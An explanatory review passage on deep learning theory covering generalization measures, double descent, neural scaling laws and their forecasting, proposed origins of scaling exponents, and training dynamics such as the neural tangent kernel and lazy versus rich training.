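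Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a real network with 100,000 units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point straight to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the new points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. Their proof doesn't rule out one-sided bounds, which limit only how much worse the test error can be than the training error, or bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization.

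*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) later showed that generalization bounds cannot be uniformly tight for overparameterized models, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to draw test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model gets bigger and then rises as it starts to overfit. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model is just big enough to fit every training example. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and found it in neural networks, collections of decision trees and simpler models.

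The seedling model is exactly at the threshold because it has two weights and two training plants. Only one line passes through both plants, so training converges to that line, which has a test loss of 1. Adding a third weight, for age squared, allows infinitely many curves through the same two points. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as Zhang and colleagues noted for linear models in general. That curve is roughly height = 1.14 + 0.79 × age + 0.07 × age², and its test loss is 0.87.

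Something similar happens in larger linear models. At the threshold, the single solution has to fit all the noise in the data, which can require extreme weights. Beyond it, more than one solution fits, and training may favor those that generalize. Wilson describes this change using effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. In both a linear model and an 18-layer image network, effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell, and the second descent in test loss closely tracked that fall.

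Wilson traces observations of double descent back to at least 1989, long before deep learning. Double descent may not contradict the textbooks. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) explains that the classical trade-off concerns new measurements at the same inputs as the training data, such as measuring more seedlings at exactly one and two weeks. All models that fit the training data perfectly make the same predictions at those inputs and so have the same error, which means a second descent can appear only when the inputs are new too.

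Theory explains double descent well for linear models, but the case for deep networks still rests partly on analogy. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) notes that the linear models that are easiest to analyze don't show the full phenomenon. It separates the sources of randomness in training to see which of them cause the error to peak.

### Ranking the measures

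A generalization measure is a number, computed from a trained network, that should be larger when the generalization gap is larger. Theorists have proposed dozens of them. Most of the bounds behind these measures are vacuous, so researchers usually test whether a measure ranks networks correctly by generalization gap.

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation. Suppose four networks have generalization gaps of 4, 6, 9 and 12 points, and a measure gives them values of 10, 30, 20 and 40. The measure orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses the middle two networks, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect measure scores 1, a useless one scores about 0, and one that reverses every pair scores −1.

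Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 by varying seven hyperparameters, with three choices for each. Repeat runs and a second dataset, of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have helped to predict which networks generalized better.

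A plain rank correlation can be misleading. A measure that depended only on the number of layers and was otherwise random would score 0.36, because depth had a strong effect on the gap in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a controlled score, which compares networks that differ in only one hyperparameter and averages the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores only 0.11 on it.

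| Measure | Rank correlation | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Depth only (thought experiment) | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random noise of about 2 points added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound, which comes from a proven theorem, ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. The theorem still holds, because a bound far above 100% remains true whether it rises or falls. The path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every route through the network, did better. The best measures in the table were based on sharpness, here meaning how small a change to the weights raises the training error to 10%. The scaled version even beat the noisy copy of the true gap on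 the controlled score.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. They compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, grouped so that the two networks in each pair differed in one known way, such as having two layers instead of three. They discarded groups whose differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Every measure had at least one group in which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

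This standard is severe because one bad group outweighs thousands of good ones, so the breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, although some norm-based ones failed on small, shallow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely when they went from four to five. The effect of width was hard to test because only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

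Scores from the two studies can't be read as a trend because the methods differed. Dziugaite and colleagues used networks without dropout, whereas most networks in the earlier study had it, and they filtered out noise that the earlier study had kept. A lower score in 2020 therefore doesn't mean understanding had declined.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) offered a cleaner test in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, inviting anyone to submit a measure that predicts generalization. According to CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), the contest ran from July to November, and the organizers evaluated the final entries on private data, so entrants could not tune a measure to the networks used to judge it. A contest like this could track progress if someone repeated it every few years under the same rules. A good score would still show only that a measure predicts well. As Dziugaite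 and colleagues point out, error on held-out data is an excellent predictor of generalization but explains nothing. In the paper on the results, Jiang, Natekar and colleagues (2021) still wrote that conventional statistical learning had not satisfactorily explained why deep learning works.

### Measures that change when the network hardly does

Zhang and Louis (2025) tested whether a measure stays stable when a change in training barely affects test error. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on increasing amounts of FashionMNIST data. With stochastic gradient descent (the version that uses small random batches) at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and had no steady trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000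 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was much the same in all three cases.

In another experiment, they replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, which raises the test error. Changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the direction in which the path norm changed as that share grew. Someone who tried only one of these learning rates could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about how the path norm relates to generalization from someone who tried only the other.

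One problem is that the size of the weights can change without affecting what a network does. Many modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying the weights before a rescaling step by ten leaves the output the same. Zhang and Louis proved that, in such networks, an ordinary run with a fixed learning rate has an exact counterpart whose learning rate grows exponentially. The two networks make identical predictions at every step, but the weights of one can become enormously larger. A measure that depends on the size of the weights will give them different values, at least one of which must be misleading.

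Zhang and Louis accept that the choice of optimizer affects which function a network learns and that a good measure should reflect this, but they want the measure to change only when the predictions change. Stability alone doesn't make a measure good. The number of parameters was among their most stable measures, but it had a negative rank correlation in Jiang and colleagues' study. A PAC-Bayes measure that is less sensitive to the optimizer gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on them differ widely.

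### How much the older theories explain

Wilson argues that random-label fitting, double descent and the success of very large networks are neither new nor unique to deep learning. In his view, a model needs enough flexibility to fit any data and a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for simple solutions that still allows complex ones when simple ones fit the data poorly.

His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, the coefficient of x¹⁰ is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as the constant term. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. It therefore behaves much like the networks in the random-label experiment, although its workings are easy to understand. A Gaussian process, an older statistical model, also reproduces the experiment's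 results on CIFAR-10 when only some of the labels are wrong. It fits all the labels, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more of them are altered.

Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is the main source of the preference for simplicity. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until they found a network that fit the training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. This suggests that most weight settings that fit the data also generalize, though the usual training methods may still help.

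The examples make a strong case that these behaviors don't contradict older theory, but the case that the theory explains them quantitatively is weaker. Wilson cites the 16.6% error bound on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but Lotfi and colleagues themselves discounted that figure because the prior came partly from the training data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make the more basic objection that classical theorems connect generalization with the simplicity of a class of functions, while Wilson's account depends on the simplicity of individual functions. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and no theorem shows that one language is right for real data. In the seedling example, whether the preference for small weights helped depended on the features. Adding a weight for age squared lowered the test loss from 1 to 0.87, but adding another for age cubed raised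 it to 2.6, even though training still picked the smallest weights that fit.

PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds apply to individual functions, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. But these bounds are tight only if a function that fits the data has a short description under the chosen prior. Wilson argues that neural networks and real-world data both tend toward simplicity, and he cites experiments that support this. If he is right, the bounds explain why a compressible network that fits its training data generalizes. Much of the explanation still depends on the empirical claim that such networks exist for photographs and text.

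Wilson lists several things that remain poorly understood. Neural networks learn their own features, so two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle can end up close together inside the network even if their pixels have little in common. It isn't clear why networks learn such features so efficiently. Separately trained networks can also usually be joined by a path through weight space along which the training loss stays close to zero, which is much less common in other models. According to Wilson, larger networks also often compress to smaller files after training than small networks do. His explanation of why larger networks generalize better depends on this, but the evidence from bounds is mixed, because the bounds for GPT-2 improved only slightly and irregularly with size. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simplicity.

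## Scaling laws as forecasts and as unexplained regularities

Nobody has fully explained why larger networks generalize better, but engineers can often predict by how much. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extend it to the model they want to build. These forecasts have usually been accurate for loss, but less consistently so for benchmark scores. Researchers still disagree about what determines the curve's steepness, although in 2026 some began to derive it from theory and compare the result with measurements.

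### A floor and two power laws

The usual scaling law for language models has the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor. Text is never completely predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and all the constants come from fitting the formula to past runs.

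The exponents a and b determine how much more scale a given improvement requires. Halving the term A/N^a takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, which is four times as many when a is 0.5, about 1,000 times when a is 0.1, and about a million times when a is 0.05.

An error in the estimated floor can badly distort the fitted exponent. Suppose the floor is 1 and the reducible loss starts at 1 and falls with an exponent of 0.3. After a hundredfold increase in data, the total loss falls from 2 to 1.25. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two values gives an exponent of 0.10. That exponent implies that halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data, whereas halving the reducible part takes only about ten times as much. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the floor can shrink the estimated exponent by more than half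 in practice.

Researchers were already studying such learning curves in 1993. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues found that deep networks improve smoothly as a power of the amount of data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized the formula above in 2022 with a family of models called Chinchilla.

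Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with fixed compute a bigger model sees less text. The loss is lowest when model size grows as compute^(b/(a+b)) and the amount of text grows as compute^(a/(a+b)). Kaplan's group concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text, while Hoffmann's group concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, as they do when a = b. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that following Kaplan's rule led developers to train several early language models on too little text.

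In 2024, other researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models. These included how to warm up the learning rate, whether to tune hyperparameters separately for each size, and whether to count the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a six-layer model of width 500 has about 18 million parameters in its layers and 25 million in the table. A 40-layer model of width 5,000 has about 12 billion in its layers and 250 million in the table. The larger model is about 285 times the size of the smaller one with the table included and 670 times without it. Kaplan's group left the table out, which made the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy with two-layer models by changing only how they counted parameters.

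### Forecasting the loss

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to its 2023 report, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recall in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that OpenAI also predicted the average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Results on single problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly. These predictions are impressive, but companies have little reason to publish failed ones, so published forecasts are probably more accurate than forecasts overall.

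Lourie and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test at a much smaller scale. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters. When they tried 4 settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 settings a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 8% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. This may explain why an earlier survey found that laws based on models below 100 million parameters were unreliable.

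Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Far beyond the fitted runs, the reducible loss is almost gone, so the forecast depends mostly on an estimate of the floor, the loss that scaling can't remove, which small runs hardly constrain. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. They also compared two ways of placing the normalization layers in a transformer. The arrangement that scaled better over the sizes they tested stayed ahead in the forecast if both had the same floor, but the other eventually overtook it if each had its own.

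### Forecasting what a model can do

People who pay for a large model care about what it can do, and loss is only a stand-in for that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, they fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

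That percentage depends partly on how people run the tests. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them behaved differently there. Scores on a set of commonsense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with better measurements.

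Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute, with the formula

−log(accuracy) = A/compute^α

after correcting for lucky guesses. According to this formula, whatever increase in compute takes a model from 25% to 50% will also take it from 50% to 71%, and then from 71% to 84%. They fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

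The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed in this test, and excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing. Their method therefore can't forecast when a model will start to solve a task that smaller models fail completely, which is often what people most want to know. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with a thousand in the GPT-4 forecast.

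A close fit to past results is weak evidence that a forecast will hold. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives an example from one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. A curve relating loss to accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, explained more than 90% of the variation over the first 80,000 steps, but its prediction for step 1.4 million was off by nine percentage points. A prediction based on a measure tailored to the task, which used examples of expert solutions, was off by 0.3 points.

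Sudden jumps in ability are the hardest to forecast. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones abruptly succeed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring can create the jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it gets them all right. As its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The underlying skill improved steadily, and someone who measured accuracy on single steps could have predicted the success. But Lourie and colleagues (2025) note that some jumps remain "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics.

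Loss remains useful for comparing models trained on the same data, even where nobody can forecast their abilities. Research that Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite found that such models have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. This doesn't hold for models trained on different data, so loss is a poor guide for choosing training data.

### Where the exponents might come from

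A forecaster can use exponents taken from a fit, but a theory should explain their values. Most early attempts to explain them focused on the data.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan treated learning as approximating a function over the space of inputs. If the data vary in only d independent directions, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. Dividing the manifold into N patches makes each patch about N^(−1/d) across. A linear approximation within a patch has an error proportional to the square of the patch's width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Data with 40 dimensions would then give an exponent of 0.1. Sharma and Kaplan tested this prediction on networks trained to imitate other networks whose properties they could adjust, and on image classifiers and language models. The dimension of real text has to be estimated, so any error in the estimate carries over to the predicted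 exponent.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. If the k-th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.1), the skills after the first n have a total frequency roughly proportional to n^(−0.1). The loss therefore falls with an exponent of 0.1 as the number of learned skills grows. Word frequencies follow a similar power law, known as Zipf's law, which makes the idea plausible for language. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two real collections of text. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but the toy model is far simpler than a working language model.

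Kernel theories lead to much the same sum. A kernel method is a linear model with fixed features, such as a seedling's age, age squared and age cubed. Each combination of features has a strength, called an eigenvalue, and the model learns the strong combinations first. If the kth largest eigenvalue falls as k^(−s) and there is plenty of data, the remaining loss falls as N^(−(s−1)). This theory predicts exponents for kernel methods, but large language models learn their own features, and nobody has shown that they follow the same rule.

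Barkeshli and colleagues found that a power law in the loss does not require one in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points joined at random by 50,000 links. The points all have roughly the same number of links, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with an exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. When they trained on artificial text of increasing complexity, the model-size exponent changed steadily while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The data can therefore influence an exponent without causing the power law.

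Superposition, the storage of more concepts than a network has dimensions, could explain scaling laws without assuming a power law in the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model must represent more than 50,000 tokens as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions overlap, so activating one partly activates others. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/m. If these overlaps cause most of the error, doubling a model's width should halve the part of the loss they cause.

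In a toy network with strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of concept frequencies. When superposition was weak, the loss depended on those frequencies, as in the skills account. Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. These values are near 1, though the first is more than two standard errors below it. Wider models also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't show that width alone lowered the loss.

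### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of text

The Chinchilla exponents had been public for three years when the superposition theory appeared. A harder test is to calculate an exponent from something other than a loss curve and then measure it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this for language models limited by the amount of training text.

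Their theory is that more text lets a model make use of words further back. Two tokens n places apart are correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls as n^(−β). A sample of D tokens also contains chance correlations of about D^(−1/2), which hide any real ones that are weaker. The model can therefore learn to use tokens only up to a distance n*, where the two are equal:

n* = D^(1/(2β))

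Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty falls toward its floor as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within reach, substituting n* for n gives

reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Ten times as much text should let a model use context 3.7 times as long and reduce the loss by 35%. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

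They trained models similar to GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on increasing amounts of text from both collections. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within error over most of the TinyStories curve and all of the WikiText one. The theory also makes a more demanding prediction. Models have a separate loss curve for each number of preceding tokens, and all these curves should coincide when the axes are rescaled using β and γ. They approximately did. On TinyStories, moving β outside its error range made the match visibly worse for most models, although one LLaMA-style model matched better with a lower β.

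The prediction wasn't fully independent of training. There are far too many possible sequences of preceding tokens to estimate γ by counting them in text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. They therefore partly predicted how loss falls with more data from how it falls with longer context. Several kinds of model, including one that looks up matching passages instead of using a neural network, gave consistent values of γ. This suggests that γ is a property of the text.

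Two other limits matter more. The predictions for the two collections differ by 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028, so the experiment barely tests whether different text leads to different exponents. The models could also use only a few tens of tokens at a time, whereas large commercial models can take in more than 100,000 and train on trillions. Within that range, the experiment is still the strongest case of a theory predicting an exponent for natural language. Two months later, Simon and colleagues still listed predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

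### The case for one-third

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) expect the data exponent to be about one-third for nearly any large collection of text. They trace it to the softmax, a function that turns a score for each possible token into a probability. To give a token a probability close to 1, a model has to score that token far above the others, so the scores keep growing during training.

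Let s be the typical size of the scores. Once s is large, the model gets the clear cases right, and most of the remaining error comes from near ties between two tokens. The share of cases close enough to count as ties is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s². Therefore s³ grows in proportion to training time t, s grows as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Large models usually see each piece of text only once, so training time and the amount of data grow together and the exponent is the same for both.

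Liu and Gore also argue that the loss falls as 1/width and 1/depth. The number of parameters is proportional to width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the exponent for model size is one-third as well. Dividing compute optimally between model size and data gives an exponent of one-sixth for compute, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute.

The evidence for a training-time exponent of one-third is fairly good. Fits that left the exponent free gave values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The Chinchilla models are a less exacting test, because one-third lies between the two estimates of their data exponent, but so do many other values. Hoffmann's group reported 0.28, while a later fit to reconstructed data from the same models gave 0.37. Halving the data term takes 12 times as much text with the first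 exponent and 6.5 times with the second.

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with the lower exponents describing early training and an exponent of one-third describing later training. The experiments also measured different things. Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models enough size and compute that only the amount of text limited their performance, while Liu and Gore mainly followed the loss over training time. The results may also differ because Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted the raw loss, which tends to lower the exponent, whereas Liu and Gore subtracted a floor.

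Training models repeatedly on the same text could help distinguish between the theories. Liu and Gore expect that extra training steps may keep lowering the loss even when the text is reused. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a model cannot learn correlations that the sample is too small to show, however many times it trains on that sample.

The explanation for the one-third exponent has already changed once. It was first attributed to the output softmax, but transformers also use softmaxes in their attention heads to select which earlier tokens to draw on. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) showed in toy networks that any softmax that has to become very selective can produce the same exponent. The scores of whichever softmax limits training should grow as t^(1/3). In the Pythia models, the scores of some attention heads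 grew this way late in training, but those of the output softmax did not. This result is useful because it tested a prediction about the network's internals, and the prediction failed for the output softmax. It also means that a loss curve with an exponent of one-third isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

### Observed compute and a theoretical limit

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020, updated 2022) is an early direct measurement of a gap between theory and practice. It compares how fast compute had grown as benchmark scores improved against how fast theory suggests it must grow.

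In statistical theory, typical prediction error falls at best as 1/√n with n training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the data, compute grows as the square of the data, and halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute. In general, compute must then grow at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error.

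Thompson and colleagues collected 1,527 papers, but few gave enough information to work out how much compute they used. The results from those that did are far above the limit.

| Task | Models | Power of performance (95% interval) | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | — | 4 | 16 times |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 80 | 12.1 (10.6–14.1) | About 4,400 times |
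| Object detection | 20 | 16.0 (13.0–21.3) | About 66,000 times |
| Question answering | 12 | 10.5 (8.3–14.3) | About 1,400 times |
| Finding names in text | 12 | 37.2 (20.4–200) | About 160 billion times |

The last row rests on 12 models and a weak correlation, so it is little more than a guess. The ImageNet result is more reliable. Restricting the analysis to the most efficient models hardly changed it, and compute explained 71% of the variation in error. Three years of algorithmic progress helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing the ImageNet error from 9% to 5% would cost about a billion dollars at 2022 prices. They didn't expect anyone to spend that much, and gave the figure to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

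They also explained why scaling can look better in studies of a single family of models than across the field. Researchers often take a good model and shrink it. If the small versions are unusually bad, the curve between them and the original is steep, which looks like good scaling. The poorly tuned small models in Lourie and colleagues' experiments could mislead people in the same way.

The theoretical side of the comparison is less secure than the measurements. Thompson and colleagues call the fourth power a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and they extend it to other measures of error, including the loss used for language models. That extension can't hold in general. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the loss of a model that only counts pairs of tokens approaches its floor as 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so halving the reducible loss takes only twice the data. The measured powers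 may also be too high, because some benchmark answers are ambiguous or wrong, and Thompson and colleagues did not subtract the minimum error this creates.

For language models, Liu and Gore's later compute exponent of one-sixth means that compute grows as the sixth power of performance, much closer to the fourth power than ImageNet's twelfth. The comparison is rough, because their figure describes loss above a fitted floor within families of similar models, while Thompson and colleagues tracked raw error rates across the whole field. The difference between six and twelve therefore doesn't show progress since 2022.

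## Predictions about how training unfolds

A scaling law predicts the loss at the end of training, but not how the weights change along the way. Other theories try to predict the course of training, including what a network learns first, and to explain why its loss sometimes rises before it falls. Their predictions are exact for networks too simple to be useful. They are close for some small but realistic networks when every training step uses all the data, but engineers almost never train this way.

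### Learning one pattern at a time

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps between its layers, so it can't compute anything a single layer couldn't. Its training is still complicated, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others.

The smallest example has two weights in a row, so that output = a × b × input. Suppose the correct multiplier is p and the loss is ½(p − ab)². If a and b start out equal and the steps are small, the product q = ab changes at the rate

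rate of change of q = 2q(p − q)

q hardly changes when it is close to zero, because each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight. It then speeds up and levels off at p, which gives an S-shaped curve.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that an entire deep linear network can behave like a collection of these S-curves. The relationship between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, each with a strength p, called its singular value. Each pattern follows its own equation if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the starting weights line up with the patterns. The network then learns the strongest pattern first.

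The equation also predicts when the network learns each pattern. With a learning rate of 0.01 and two patterns of strengths 4 and 1, each with a starting product of 0.01, the network learns half of the stronger pattern after about 75 steps. By then it has learned only 4% of the weaker pattern, and it takes about 230 steps to learn half of it. A single-layer network would learn half of each pattern after 69 steps, so the order of learning comes from having more than one layer.

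Some quantities should not change during training. In the two-weight example, a² − b² keeps its starting value as long as the steps are very small. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks. These come from symmetries, such as being able to double one layer's weights and halve the next layer's without changing the network's output. Training on small random batches breaks these conservation laws slightly, in ways that theory can predict.

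Saxe derived the learning curves of deep linear networks mathematically, and they matched simulated training, so they count as real predictions. But deep linear networks aren't used in products. In ordinary networks the result holds only as a tendency for simpler functions to appear before more complex ones, and the formula doesn't predict when each will appear.

### The neural tangent kernel

Another way to make training solvable is to keep the nonlinear steps but assume that the weights barely move. Over a short enough distance any smooth curve is nearly straight, so the output changes in proportion to the changes in the weights.

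This assumption becomes accurate in very wide networks. Suppose the output is a sum over n hidden units, divided by √n to stop it growing with width. Each unit's weight then has to move by only about 1/√n to change the output by 1, because the small changes add up. That is about 0.1 with 100 units and 0.001 with a million.

In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues described training with the neural tangent kernel, which has one entry for every pair of inputs. Each entry is the sum, over all the weights, of the output's slope with respect to that weight at one input times its slope at the other. The entry measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other. In the one-weight seedling model, the slope is the plant's age in weeks. The entry for one week and three weeks is therefore 3, and the entry for one week with itself is 1, so a step that raises the one-week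 prediction by 1 cm raises the three-week prediction by 3 cm.

In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the kernel keeps the value it had before training. Training with squared error and small steps then becomes a kernel method with fixed features. The error in each combination of features shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by that combination's eigenvalue, so there are no S-curves. The theory also gives the expected test error once the structure of the data is known, and Simon and colleagues show that these predictions closely match experiments. The theory reproduces double descent and shows how a network's architecture determines which functions the network learns easily.

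Anyone can compute the kernel, and so make the prediction, before the first training step. But kernel theory describes networks whose weights, and therefore internal features, barely change during training, and useful networks usually don't train this way. The theory therefore tends to overestimate how much data a network needs. Theorists have proved that networks able to learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on some tasks where the answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input.

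### Lazy and rich training

Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named this kind of training "lazy" in 2019. Dividing the sum over hidden units by n instead of √n produces the alternative, "rich" training. Each weight then has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is, and the features change along with the weights.

A small experiment of theirs, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows the difference in networks of finite width. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three, on inputs of two numbers. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved but the loss still fell, so a falling loss does not prove that a network has learned new features.

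Lazy training may matter in practice for fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished language model a little further on a new task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly lazy. Theorists now mostly regard the rich limit as the relevant one for training from scratch. That limit led to maximal update parameterization, a method for choosing hyperparameters.

Rich training is much harder to solve. Theorists have exact results for particular cases, such as two-layer networks whose units square their inputs, but no common framework. Many of them assume that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit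 that couldn't be obtained in any other way.

### The edge of stability

The theories above mostly assume very small steps. Engineers use larger ones to save time, and larger steps can make training unstable.

If the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The seedling loss has a curvature of 5, so its training fails when η is above 0.4. With η = 0.01, training fails when the curvature is above 200. At a curvature of 210, each step multiplies the distance by −1.1, so the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum and ends up 10% further away. After 50 steps, the distance has grown more than a hundredfold.

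The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction, and its largest value at the current weights is called the sharpness. Classical advice is to choose a learning rate η small enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

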